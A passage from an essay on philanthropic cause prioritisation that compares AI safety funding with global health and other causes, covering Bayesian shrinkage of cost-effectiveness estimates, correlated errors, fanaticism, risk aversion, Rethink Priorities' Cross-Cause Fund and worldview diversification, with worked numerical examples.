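Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but not with always using normal or lognormal priors. Some health programmes do harm, and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit, so neither distribution fits exactly. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* finds that Pareto and lognormal distributions both fit data on global health programmes well. The two differ mainly at the very top, where there are few observations.

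The choice of prior may not matter much for moderate claims, but it does for extreme ones. Under a Pareto prior in which options ten times as good are a tenth as common, a claimed multiplier of one million with an error of one order of magnitude shrinks to about 5,000, compared with 16 under the narrow lognormal prior. We can't tell from data on health programmes which prior has the right tail for AI safety.

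### Who chooses the prior

Changing the spread of the prior moved the mean multiplier from 7 to 119, so whoever chooses the spread has a great deal of influence over the result. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, illustrated this with an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100. He assumed that this figure was at the edge of the best 5% of charities working on the disease. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they spanned only one. Barry thought this difference explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was recommending charities largely on the basis of such estimates.

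People can also disagree about which options to include in the prior. A prior for AI safety research might come from charities in general, from scientific research, or from past attempts to make new technologies safer. GiveWell's post acknowledges that such choices are debatable, and Karnofsky preferred an openly stated intuition to a formula that left out most of what he knew. But a donor's intuition may just reflect what they already want to fund.

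One alternative is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, using the whole group of estimates to work out how much the options really vary. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which takes this approach, as did a paper that the post's author published a year after theirs. The approach works better for 50 health programmes with measured results than for a handful of causes with no measured results.

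The centre of the prior also matters. A prior centred on 1 gives AI safety equal odds of being better or worse than the comparator. That may be too generous if the comparator is a bed net charity that GiveWell selected from hundreds of others. With a prior centred on one tenth and a spread of one order of magnitude, the estimate of 1,000 gives a median of 10 and a mean of 38.

A donor can reduce bias by writing down a prior before reading the estimate, using the same method for every option, and asking someone who favours a different cause to choose a prior too. If AI safety leads under both priors, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the lead disappears under a reasonable prior, the donor should at least stop describing it as thousandfold.

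### Estimates that share the same mistake

A donor can get a more reliable figure by averaging several estimates, but this helps less when the estimates share inputs, as estimates of AI safety's value often do. Averaging ten estimates with independent errors leaves 10% of the variance of one. But if ten people all start from Ord's 1 in 10 risk of an AI catastrophe and the true risk is 1 in 100, they will all be too optimistic about safety work, and averaging their estimates won't correct that error.

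If n estimates are equally noisy and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the share of the variance left after averaging is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Averaging ten estimates with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 leaves 0.8 + 0.2/10, or 82%, of the variance of a single estimate, so the ten are equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates. Averaging a million estimates with the same correlation would still leave about 80%.

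Correlation between the estimates' errors changes how far their average should shrink toward the prior. Suppose ten estimates have a geometric mean of 1,000, each with an error of one order of magnitude, and the prior is centered on 1 with a spread of half an order. If the errors are independent, the median multiplier is about 139. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 5, only slightly more than the 4 that a single estimate would give.

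GiveWell's post therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In a later post, GiveWell recommended examining charities from as many angles as possible when information is poor. For AI safety, a record of which past projects changed a company's behaviour would add more than another calculation based on the same estimate of takeover risk. Disagreement among forecasters who use different methods is useful for the same reason, though it makes the result look less certain.

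If a donor overestimates the value of saving a life by the same factor for every cause, the error cancels when they compare two causes. An error about AI usually won't cancel, because it affects AI safety much more than bed nets.

### Side effects

Tomasik gives a different reason to doubt enormous multipliers. Every charity has many side effects, and being 1,000 times as good as another charity at its main purpose doesn't make its side effects 1,000 times as good. In his example, one charity scores 1,000 on its main effect and the other scores 1. Their side effects add 10, 40 and −20 to the first score, and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 to the second. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147.

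People and ideas also move between causes. Suppose every dollar given to global health eventually leads to one extra cent for AI safety, because some donors start by funding bed nets and later become interested in AI. Global health is then at least 1% as valuable as AI safety, and the multiplier can't exceed 100, even if the future contains 10³⁰ lives. If the figure were a hundredth of a cent, the limit would be 10,000. Nobody knows the figure, but the multiplier could be 10³⁰ only if the figure were almost exactly zero.

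Tomasik also argues that exceptional opportunities attract money. In 2014 he guessed that the technical problem of controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, and he predicted that it would become a mainstream subject. Coefficient Giving alone was on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI work in 2026. With logarithmic returns, a thousandfold increase in funding makes the next dollar a thousandth as valuable. But some of the early money helped cause that increase, and Tomasik considers this arguably the early money's most important effect.

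He concludes that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in expected value, and by less than about 5 times within a field. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replies that side effects may multiply the main effect instead of adding to it. For example, a programme that saves more children also leaves more people to work, study and help others. If the total is the main effect times a side-effect factor, a thousandfold difference in the main effect carries over to the total, as long as the factor has the same average for both charities and is uncorrelated with the main effect.

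Both models are probably partly right. The multiplying model fits side effects that grow with the number of children saved, while the adding model fits donors moving from one cause to another. Additive effects are enough to make astronomical multipliers implausible, but they don't rule out large ones.

Tomasik's argument is about how large a charity's effects are, not whether they are good. He later commented that random charities may often do harm on balance. If AI safety were extremely valuable, a health charity that drew people away from it would do a lot of harm as a side effect. A donor can conclude from the argument that the total effect of global health is unlikely to be a tiny fraction of the size of AI safety's, but not that global health is nearly as good.

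### Comparing equally uncertain options

AGB advises holding both options to the same standard of evidence. A donor who follows this advice could compare AI safety with health advocacy, such as persuading a government to ban lead paint, instead of with bed nets.

Suppose a donor estimates that AI safety is 1,000 times as good as bed nets and health advocacy is 10 times as good, each with an error of one order of magnitude. AI safety seems to lead advocacy by 100 to 1. If the prior for both multipliers is centred on 1 with a spread of half an order of magnitude, the expected multipliers shrink to about 7 and 2.7, and the lead falls to 2.5 to 1. If the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, the expected multipliers are about 119 and 12, and the lead is 10 to 1.

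AI safety still comes first, because the donor has adjusted both estimates the same way. Comparing AI safety's adjusted 7 with advocacy's unadjusted 10 would wrongly favor advocacy. Choosing a comparator with similar evidence doesn't show that either option beats bed nets, and the donor still needs the prior to judge that.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Shrinkage concerns how to calculate an expected value, which is a separate question from whether to act on that value when nearly all of it comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Ord made this distinction in his reply to Karnofsky, whose post was mainly about bad calculations.

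Fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than any guaranteed benefit if the prize is large enough. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends it with an argument that starts from ordinary choices. Suppose one option saves 1,000 lives for certain and another has a 99% chance of saving a million. Most people would choose the second. They would probably also give up 1% of that probability for a chance to save a billion, and so on. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of success is about 1 in 540 million. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends with something better than the starting point, the final gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

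One way to reject that conclusion is to hold that, at some step, no number of extra lives makes up for a 1% cut in the probability, but it is hard to explain why it would be that step and not the one before. Another is to hold that the value of extra lives levels off as the total grows. Whether a donor should take a gamble could then depend on how many people lived in ancient India, whom the donor cannot affect.

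However, fanaticism recommends actions that almost everybody finds absurd. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Philosophers such as Bradley Monton would therefore treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In practice, nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion either, or be sure that an action with such remote benefits isn't slightly more likely to do harm than good.

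The case for AI safety as a whole doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10, and many people would reject 1 in a million as far too low. But if $2.4 billion cuts the risk by one percentage point, a single donor's $10,000 gift has only about a 1 in 24 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

That chance is small because the gift is a small share of a large effort, much as one vote is a small share of an election. If 240,000 people each gave $10,000, together they would cut the risk by one percentage point, which would save 80 million living people in expectation. If they all followed a rule to ignore any probability below one in a million, none of them would give, and that benefit would be lost. The rule makes more sense when applied to the probability that the whole effort succeeds. A donor who dislikes a high chance of achieving nothing is risk-averse,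 which is a different concern.

A donor can check whether they are relying on fanaticism by counting only living people. At $2.4 billion per percentage point, AI safety is then 100 times as good as health charities, so its advantage doesn't depend on future people. At $2.4 trillion per point, health charities are ten times as good as AI safety. Including future people under a constant 20% risk raises AI safety's multiplier from 0.1 to about 0.6, so health charities are still better. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries, the multiplier is 100.

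At that higher cost, AI safety has the higher expected value if the probability of the lasting fall in risk is above about 0.4%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is that high, but many risks that people insure against have a similar probability. A donor who thought the probability was one in a billion, and made up the difference by assuming more future lives, would be relying on fanaticism.

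## Choosing how to divide the money

After estimating what each option does in each scenario and shrinking the less reliable estimates, a donor still has to decide how to divide the money. In the illustrative timelines table, AI safety averages 28.8 units of good per dollar and the school programme averages 20.2. The two values are negatively correlated (about −0.75) because AI safety does the most good if AI arrives early, while the school programme does the most if it arrives late.

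This correlation doesn't affect which option has the higher expected value. E(B − A) always equals E(B) − E(A), so moving a dollar to AI safety gains 8.6 units on average with or without it. Correlation between the inputs to a single estimate does change that estimate's average, but once both averages are right, a risk-neutral donor who has to pick one option can ignore the correlation between the options.

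Other donors need to consider uncertainty about the AI timeline because it affects how often AI safety beats the programme, how much the results of a mixed portfolio vary, and how valuable it would be to know the timeline before giving.

### Drawing one timeline for every option

With three scenarios and two options, a donor can do all the arithmetic by hand. Simulation helps when the values within each scenario are uncertain too. Each run works as follows:

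1. Draw one timeline and takeoff speed at random, using the joint probabilities.
2. Work out what a dollar does for every option on that timeline, drawing any remaining inputs from ranges that suit it.
3. Record each option's value and the difference between them.

After many runs, the donor averages each option's values and compares the averages. The donor also needs to draw one value per run for each other input the options share, such as the chance of an AI takeover.

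The usual mistake is to draw a separate AI timeline for each option within the same simulation run. Some runs then combine a three-year timeline for safety research with a thirty-year timeline for education, although both cannot be true.

| | One shared timeline | Separate timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of AI safety, per dollar | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Runs in which AI safety does more good | 60% | 52% |
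| Standard deviation of the difference | 50 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of an even split | 13 | 20 |

The share of runs an option wins is a poor guide to its expected value. If the programme produced 21 units in the medium scenario instead of 10, AI safety would win only 20% of the runs but still have the higher expected value, 28.8 compared with 24.6.

Simulation also works badly when most of the value comes from rare outcomes. An outcome with a one in a million chance fails to appear in 150,000 runs about 86% of the time. Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model, which uses 150,000 runs, had this problem. Projects to reduce existential risk had the highest expected value over the long term, but the estimate switched between positive and negative from one simulation to the next and took billions of runs to stabilize. The default settings avoid some of this by ignoring everything after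 1,000 years, a limit that a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement considered extremely short for work on existential risk. A donor who can identify the rare outcome in advance can calculate its value separately and multiply it by its probability, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the outcome appears in a simulation.

### The break-even probability

AI safety beats the programme by 99 units in the short scenario and 10 in the medium one, and loses by 38 in the long one. It therefore has the higher expected value if

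99 × P(short) + 10 × P(medium) > 38 × P(long).

If the medium scenario stays at 0.4, the short and long scenarios share the remaining 0.6, and AI safety wins only if the short scenario has a probability above about 14%. The threshold changes with the medium scenario's probability:

| Probability of the medium scenario | Short scenario must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 7% |

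The same method works for the value estimates. With the original probabilities, AI safety loses its lead if a dollar spent on it does less than 57 units of good in the short-timeline scenario, rather than the estimated 100, or if a dollar spent on the programme does more than 61.5 in the long-timeline scenario, rather than the estimated 40. Nobody can measure the effect of safety work precisely enough to rule out a value below 57, so the donor should treat the lead as fragile.

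An evaluator who publishes only the ratio, 1.43, hides how much the result depends on AI timelines. They could more usefully write that AI safety does more good than the programme if transformative AI has more than about a 14% chance of arriving within five years, assuming a 40% chance that it arrives in 5 to 20 years. They can then give their own estimate of 20% for the first probability and add that the ratio rises from 0.8 to 2.4 as that probability rises from 10% to 30%. This lets readers with different timelines see whether they should reach a different conclusion.

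### Dividing a budget

If every dollar does as much good as the one before, a risk-neutral donor should give the whole budget to the better option, even if it is only 1% better. Splitting makes sense for this donor only when returns diminish.

Suppose the good done by each option is its expected value times the square root of the share of the budget it receives. If x is AI safety's share, the total is 28.8√x + 20.2√(1 − x). This is highest when the last dollar does equally good work in both places, which happens when

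x/(1 − x) = (28.8/20.2)² ≈ 2.03.

AI safety then gets 67% of the money. A donor who used the mistaken multiplier of 20.8 in the same formula would give it 99.8%.

| Share to AI safety | Total good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28.8 |
| 99.8% | 29.7 |
| 67% | 35.2 |
| 50% | 34.6 |
| 0% | 20.2 |

An even split loses less than 2% of the best possible total, while following the mistaken multiplier loses about 15%. When returns diminish this quickly, a donor loses little by getting the ratio somewhat wrong, but much more by setting it fourteen times too high.

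The formula applies to all the money going to the two options, and most donors supply only a small part of that. Suppose other people have already given $80 million to AI safety and $10 million to the programme, and a donor has $10 million more. The best division of the $100 million is $67 million to AI safety and $33 million to the programme. AI safety already has more than that, so the donor should give everything to the programme. Somebody with $10,000 should do the same, because their gift is too small to change the returns to either option and splitting it would send some of the money to the less valuable one. If other funders would respond to the gift by moving their own money, the donor has to allow for that.

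### Disliking risk

A donor may also split the money to avoid a bad result. With constant returns, the standard deviation is 36 units per dollar for AI safety alone and 16 for the programme alone. An even split lowers it to 13, because each option does well where the other does badly. Giving 29% to AI safety and the rest to the programme lowers it to 8 and raises the average from the programme's 20.2 to 22.7, so a cautious donor who supports only the programme could improve both figures by adding some AI safety work.

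Some people doubt that donors have any reason to care how much outcomes vary. In economics, people dislike financial risk because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has plenty. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' work on the subject argues that this makes risk aversion nearly meaningless for losses that aren't about money, since the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. But Laura Duffy poses a choice in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* that suggests otherwise. One option has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9, but many people would still choose the first.

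Duffy distinguishes three attitudes among donors. Some dislike the chance that their own gift achieves nothing or does harm. Others want above all to prevent the worst outcomes for the world. A third group distrusts options whose probabilities are uncertain.

To model the first two attitudes, Duffy adapts a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The calculation ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For AI safety this gives 2 + 0.6 × 18 + 0.2 × 80 = 28.8, the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse donor gives those chances less weight, for example by squaring them:

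2 + 0.36 × 18 + 0.04 × 80 = 11.7.

The programme scores 11.6 by the same method, which almost eliminates AI safety's lead. The best split gives AI safety about 28% of the money and scores 18.7, compared with 18.3 for an even split.

Suppose the donor cares about how the world turns out rather than what their own gift achieves. If an early arrival is the worst scenario for the world and a late one the best, the same squaring gives the short, medium and long scenarios weights of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. A small gift to AI safety is then worth 45.9, and a small gift to the programme is worth 11.6. Two donors who dislike risk equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because one is worried about wasting money and the other about an early catastrophe.

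Duffy applied all three attitudes to projects in several causes. In the table below, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 spent, and each extra point means ten times more. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Dislikes achieving nothing or doing harm | Strongly dislikes uncertain probabilities | Wants to avoid the worst outcomes |
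|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential risk project, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer existential risk project, same duration | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Riskier existential risk project, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Safer existential risk project, same duration | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

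The riskier projects have larger expected effects but a larger chance of backfiring. The longer-lasting of these is the best option in the table for a risk-neutral donor, but the worst or joint worst for donors with two of the other attitudes. The safer projects remain good options when only the probabilities are in doubt. Choosing a safety project that is unlikely to backfire may therefore matter more to a cautious donor than choosing between AI safety and another cause.

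Moderate caution is enough to rule out all four existential risk projects. A risk-neutral person would prefer a gamble on saving 1,000 people to saving 10 for certain if the gamble had more than a 1% chance of success. According to Duffy's results, someone who would require at least a 3% chance, and who gives a project credit only if it actually prevents a catastrophe, shouldn't fund any of the four.

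Health work can be risky too. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success has roughly the same expected value as the malaria charity, but its value relative to the charity falls by at least half if the donor has a low to moderate aversion to achieving nothing.

Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and the good result for hens depends on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much a hen can suffer. Duffy also evaluates each project separately, at a single moment and without diminishing returns, so a donor can't use the analysis to decide how to split a budget.

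### Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including AI. Its model starts with a range of estimates of what each fund achieves. It then scores every fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in how much weight they place on animals, future people and avoiding risk.

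According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model allocates the budget $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness of the funds that received money, so a fund that ranks first at the start can later fall behind. Because no method of combining the worldviews is generally agreed on, the model uses six, down from nine at launch, and averages the resulting allocations.

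At launch, the model dealt with AI by cutting the value of all funds outside AI safety by 40%. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said in the comments that he chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies. A sceptical commenter thought AI progress made it hard to justify giving 46% of the money to animal welfare. Davis replied that even a 90% cut would hardly raise AI safety's share. A worldview that gives little weight to long shots still does so when the alternatives become less effective. The total for catastrophic risks would fall, since the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

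The current version allows a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI makes the fund's work more valuable. The model accounts separately for the risk that extinction cuts the benefits short. This improves on the uniform cut, which treated biosecurity the same way as work that AI might replace.

A single multiplier per fund still leaves out how the fund's value depends on when AI arrives. Suppose a donor multiplies the programme's value of 40 in the long scenario by 0.505 to allow for AI, which gives the correct expected value of 20.2. If the donor then treats the programme as worth 20.2 on every timeline, an even split with AI safety appears to have a standard deviation of 18, when it is actually 13. The split also seems to do worst if AI arrives late, which is when the programme does most of its good. The multiplier is good enough for a risk-neutral worldview, but it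 can mislead risk-averse ones. Davis wants a future version to distinguish between a fund becoming less effective and becoming less likely to have any effect, and to allow for when each happens.

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first payout was just over $700,000, using a split that the model had calculated for a $200 million budget. Diminishing returns give little reason to spread $700,000 over so many recipients. The split makes more sense if the fund expects to grow a great deal, or as a compromise between worldviews with different values.

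Small changes in how the model divides total extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift a significant part of the money. On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split among those funds than in the other splits. The model can't predict how other funders will react to the fund's grants. One commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis answered that people in all three fields had complained to him that the team was too friendly to at least one of the others, and he asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong.

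### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had adopted a looser way of dividing money ten years earlier. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes it as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable factual and moral beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing the money. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. If a year of life has the same value for a hen as for a person, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They still do 100 times as much if a person counts 100 times as much as a hen, and they do no good if hens don't matter. The two options are about equally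 good only if how much a hen counts relative to a person falls in a narrow range, so a risk-neutral funder could bet on its best guess. Karnofsky accepts risk neutrality because a foundation whose grants fail suffers no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

His main argument for spreading the money is that returns diminish steeply. He guesses that, in causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder divides its budget equally among ten worldviews. The money given to nine of them produces 1 unit of good each, and the money given to the best produces 5, for a total of 14. Moving the whole budget to the best one would multiply its money by ten but only double the good it produces, from 5 units to 10.

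In this example, putting all the money into the best worldview would do more good than spreading it evenly if that worldview were more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he doubts the calculations so much that he regards the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. Someone who trusts a hundredfold multiplier for AI safety has no reason to agree that they are comparable.

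He also offers an argument that doesn't require worldviews to share a unit of value. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' priorities. Because returns diminish so steeply, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain a great deal. Diversifying also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind, and ten different long shots are more likely than one to produce a success to learn from.

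Karnofsky doesn't recommend the approach to somebody giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because a small donor doesn't run into diminishing returns. He also doesn't recommend it to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. He gives no formula for the size of each share. Open Philanthropy funded a cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more good elsewhere. It also roughly compared grants with giving cash to poor people.

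Critics have focused on how Open Philanthropy chose and weighed its worldviews. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argues that, among causes that help those alive now, the evidence strongly favours animals and most of the money should go to them within several years. The post asks the funder, if it disagrees, to publish how much more it values a unit of human welfare than the same unit of animal welfare, and what would change its mind.

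Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, supports diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews justified its grants poorly. The list included a view focused on the long-term future, a nearer-term view that counted animals and one that counted only humans. Bed nets face strong competition from AI safety on the first view and from animal welfare on the second, so large grants for global health depend on the third. Few people who have thought about animals will be comfortable with that view. Chappell suggests changing the worldviews and leaving the grants much as they are, which might look like choosing worldviews to fit the grants.

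Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, points out another problem with separate budgets. If a funder sets one fixed budget for AI and other existential risks, every extra dollar for AI has to come from work on pandemics or nuclear war. The funder's weakest grant might be in global health, but that money can't be moved to AI.

Separate budgets are easiest to defend when the disagreement is moral, because different moral views may have no common unit for measuring value. A funder can weigh different AI timelines by their probability, so reserving one budget for the view that AI will come soon and another for the view that it will come late would only discard what the funder knows about how likely each is.

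### The value of knowing the timeline

If the donor could find out the scenario before giving, they would choose AI safety in the short and medium scenarios and the programme in the long one. The expected value would be

0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 44,

compared with 28.8 for giving everything to AI safety now. With constant returns, it would be worth spending up to about a third of the budget to find out. The correlation between the options accounts for part of this gain. A simulation with separate timelines would put the value of knowing both results in advance at 39.4.

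The whole gain comes from switching to the programme in the long scenario, so the donor only needs to know whether AI will take more than 20 years. A forecast that was right about this 80% of the time, whichever answer was true, would raise the expected value to 36.2, providing about half the gain from certainty. A forecast that was right 60% of the time would add nothing, because the donor would choose AI safety whatever it predicted.

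Weaker evidence can still be useful to a funder facing diminishing returns, because the funder can adjust the split without switching completely. If new evidence moved the probabilities from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, AI safety would still rank first, but its share under the square-root formula would rise from 67% to 96%.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord writes that the uncertainty about when AI will arrive is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", when only hasty and blunt responses will be left. In the worked example, a donor who held the money for five years would achieve nothing in the short scenario. In the other 80% of cases, they would know only that AI hadn't arrived yet, and would give to the programme, which averages 25 units across the medium and long scenarios. That comes to 0.8 × 25 = 20 units, even if a dollar does as much good after the delay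 as it would now. Investment returns would have to add 44% in five years to match giving to AI safety today.

Ord recommends hedging instead, by putting somewhat more effort into scenarios where AI arrives early than their probability alone would justify, since people will be least prepared then. He treats each person's work as part of humanity's portfolio, so the right hedge depends on what everybody else is doing. A donor who has filled in a table like the one above may already have made this adjustment. The short scenario has 20% of the probability but 69% of AI safety's expected value, because the estimate of 100 units already reflects how much more the work achieves if AI comes early. Hedging further for the same reason would count that advantage twice.
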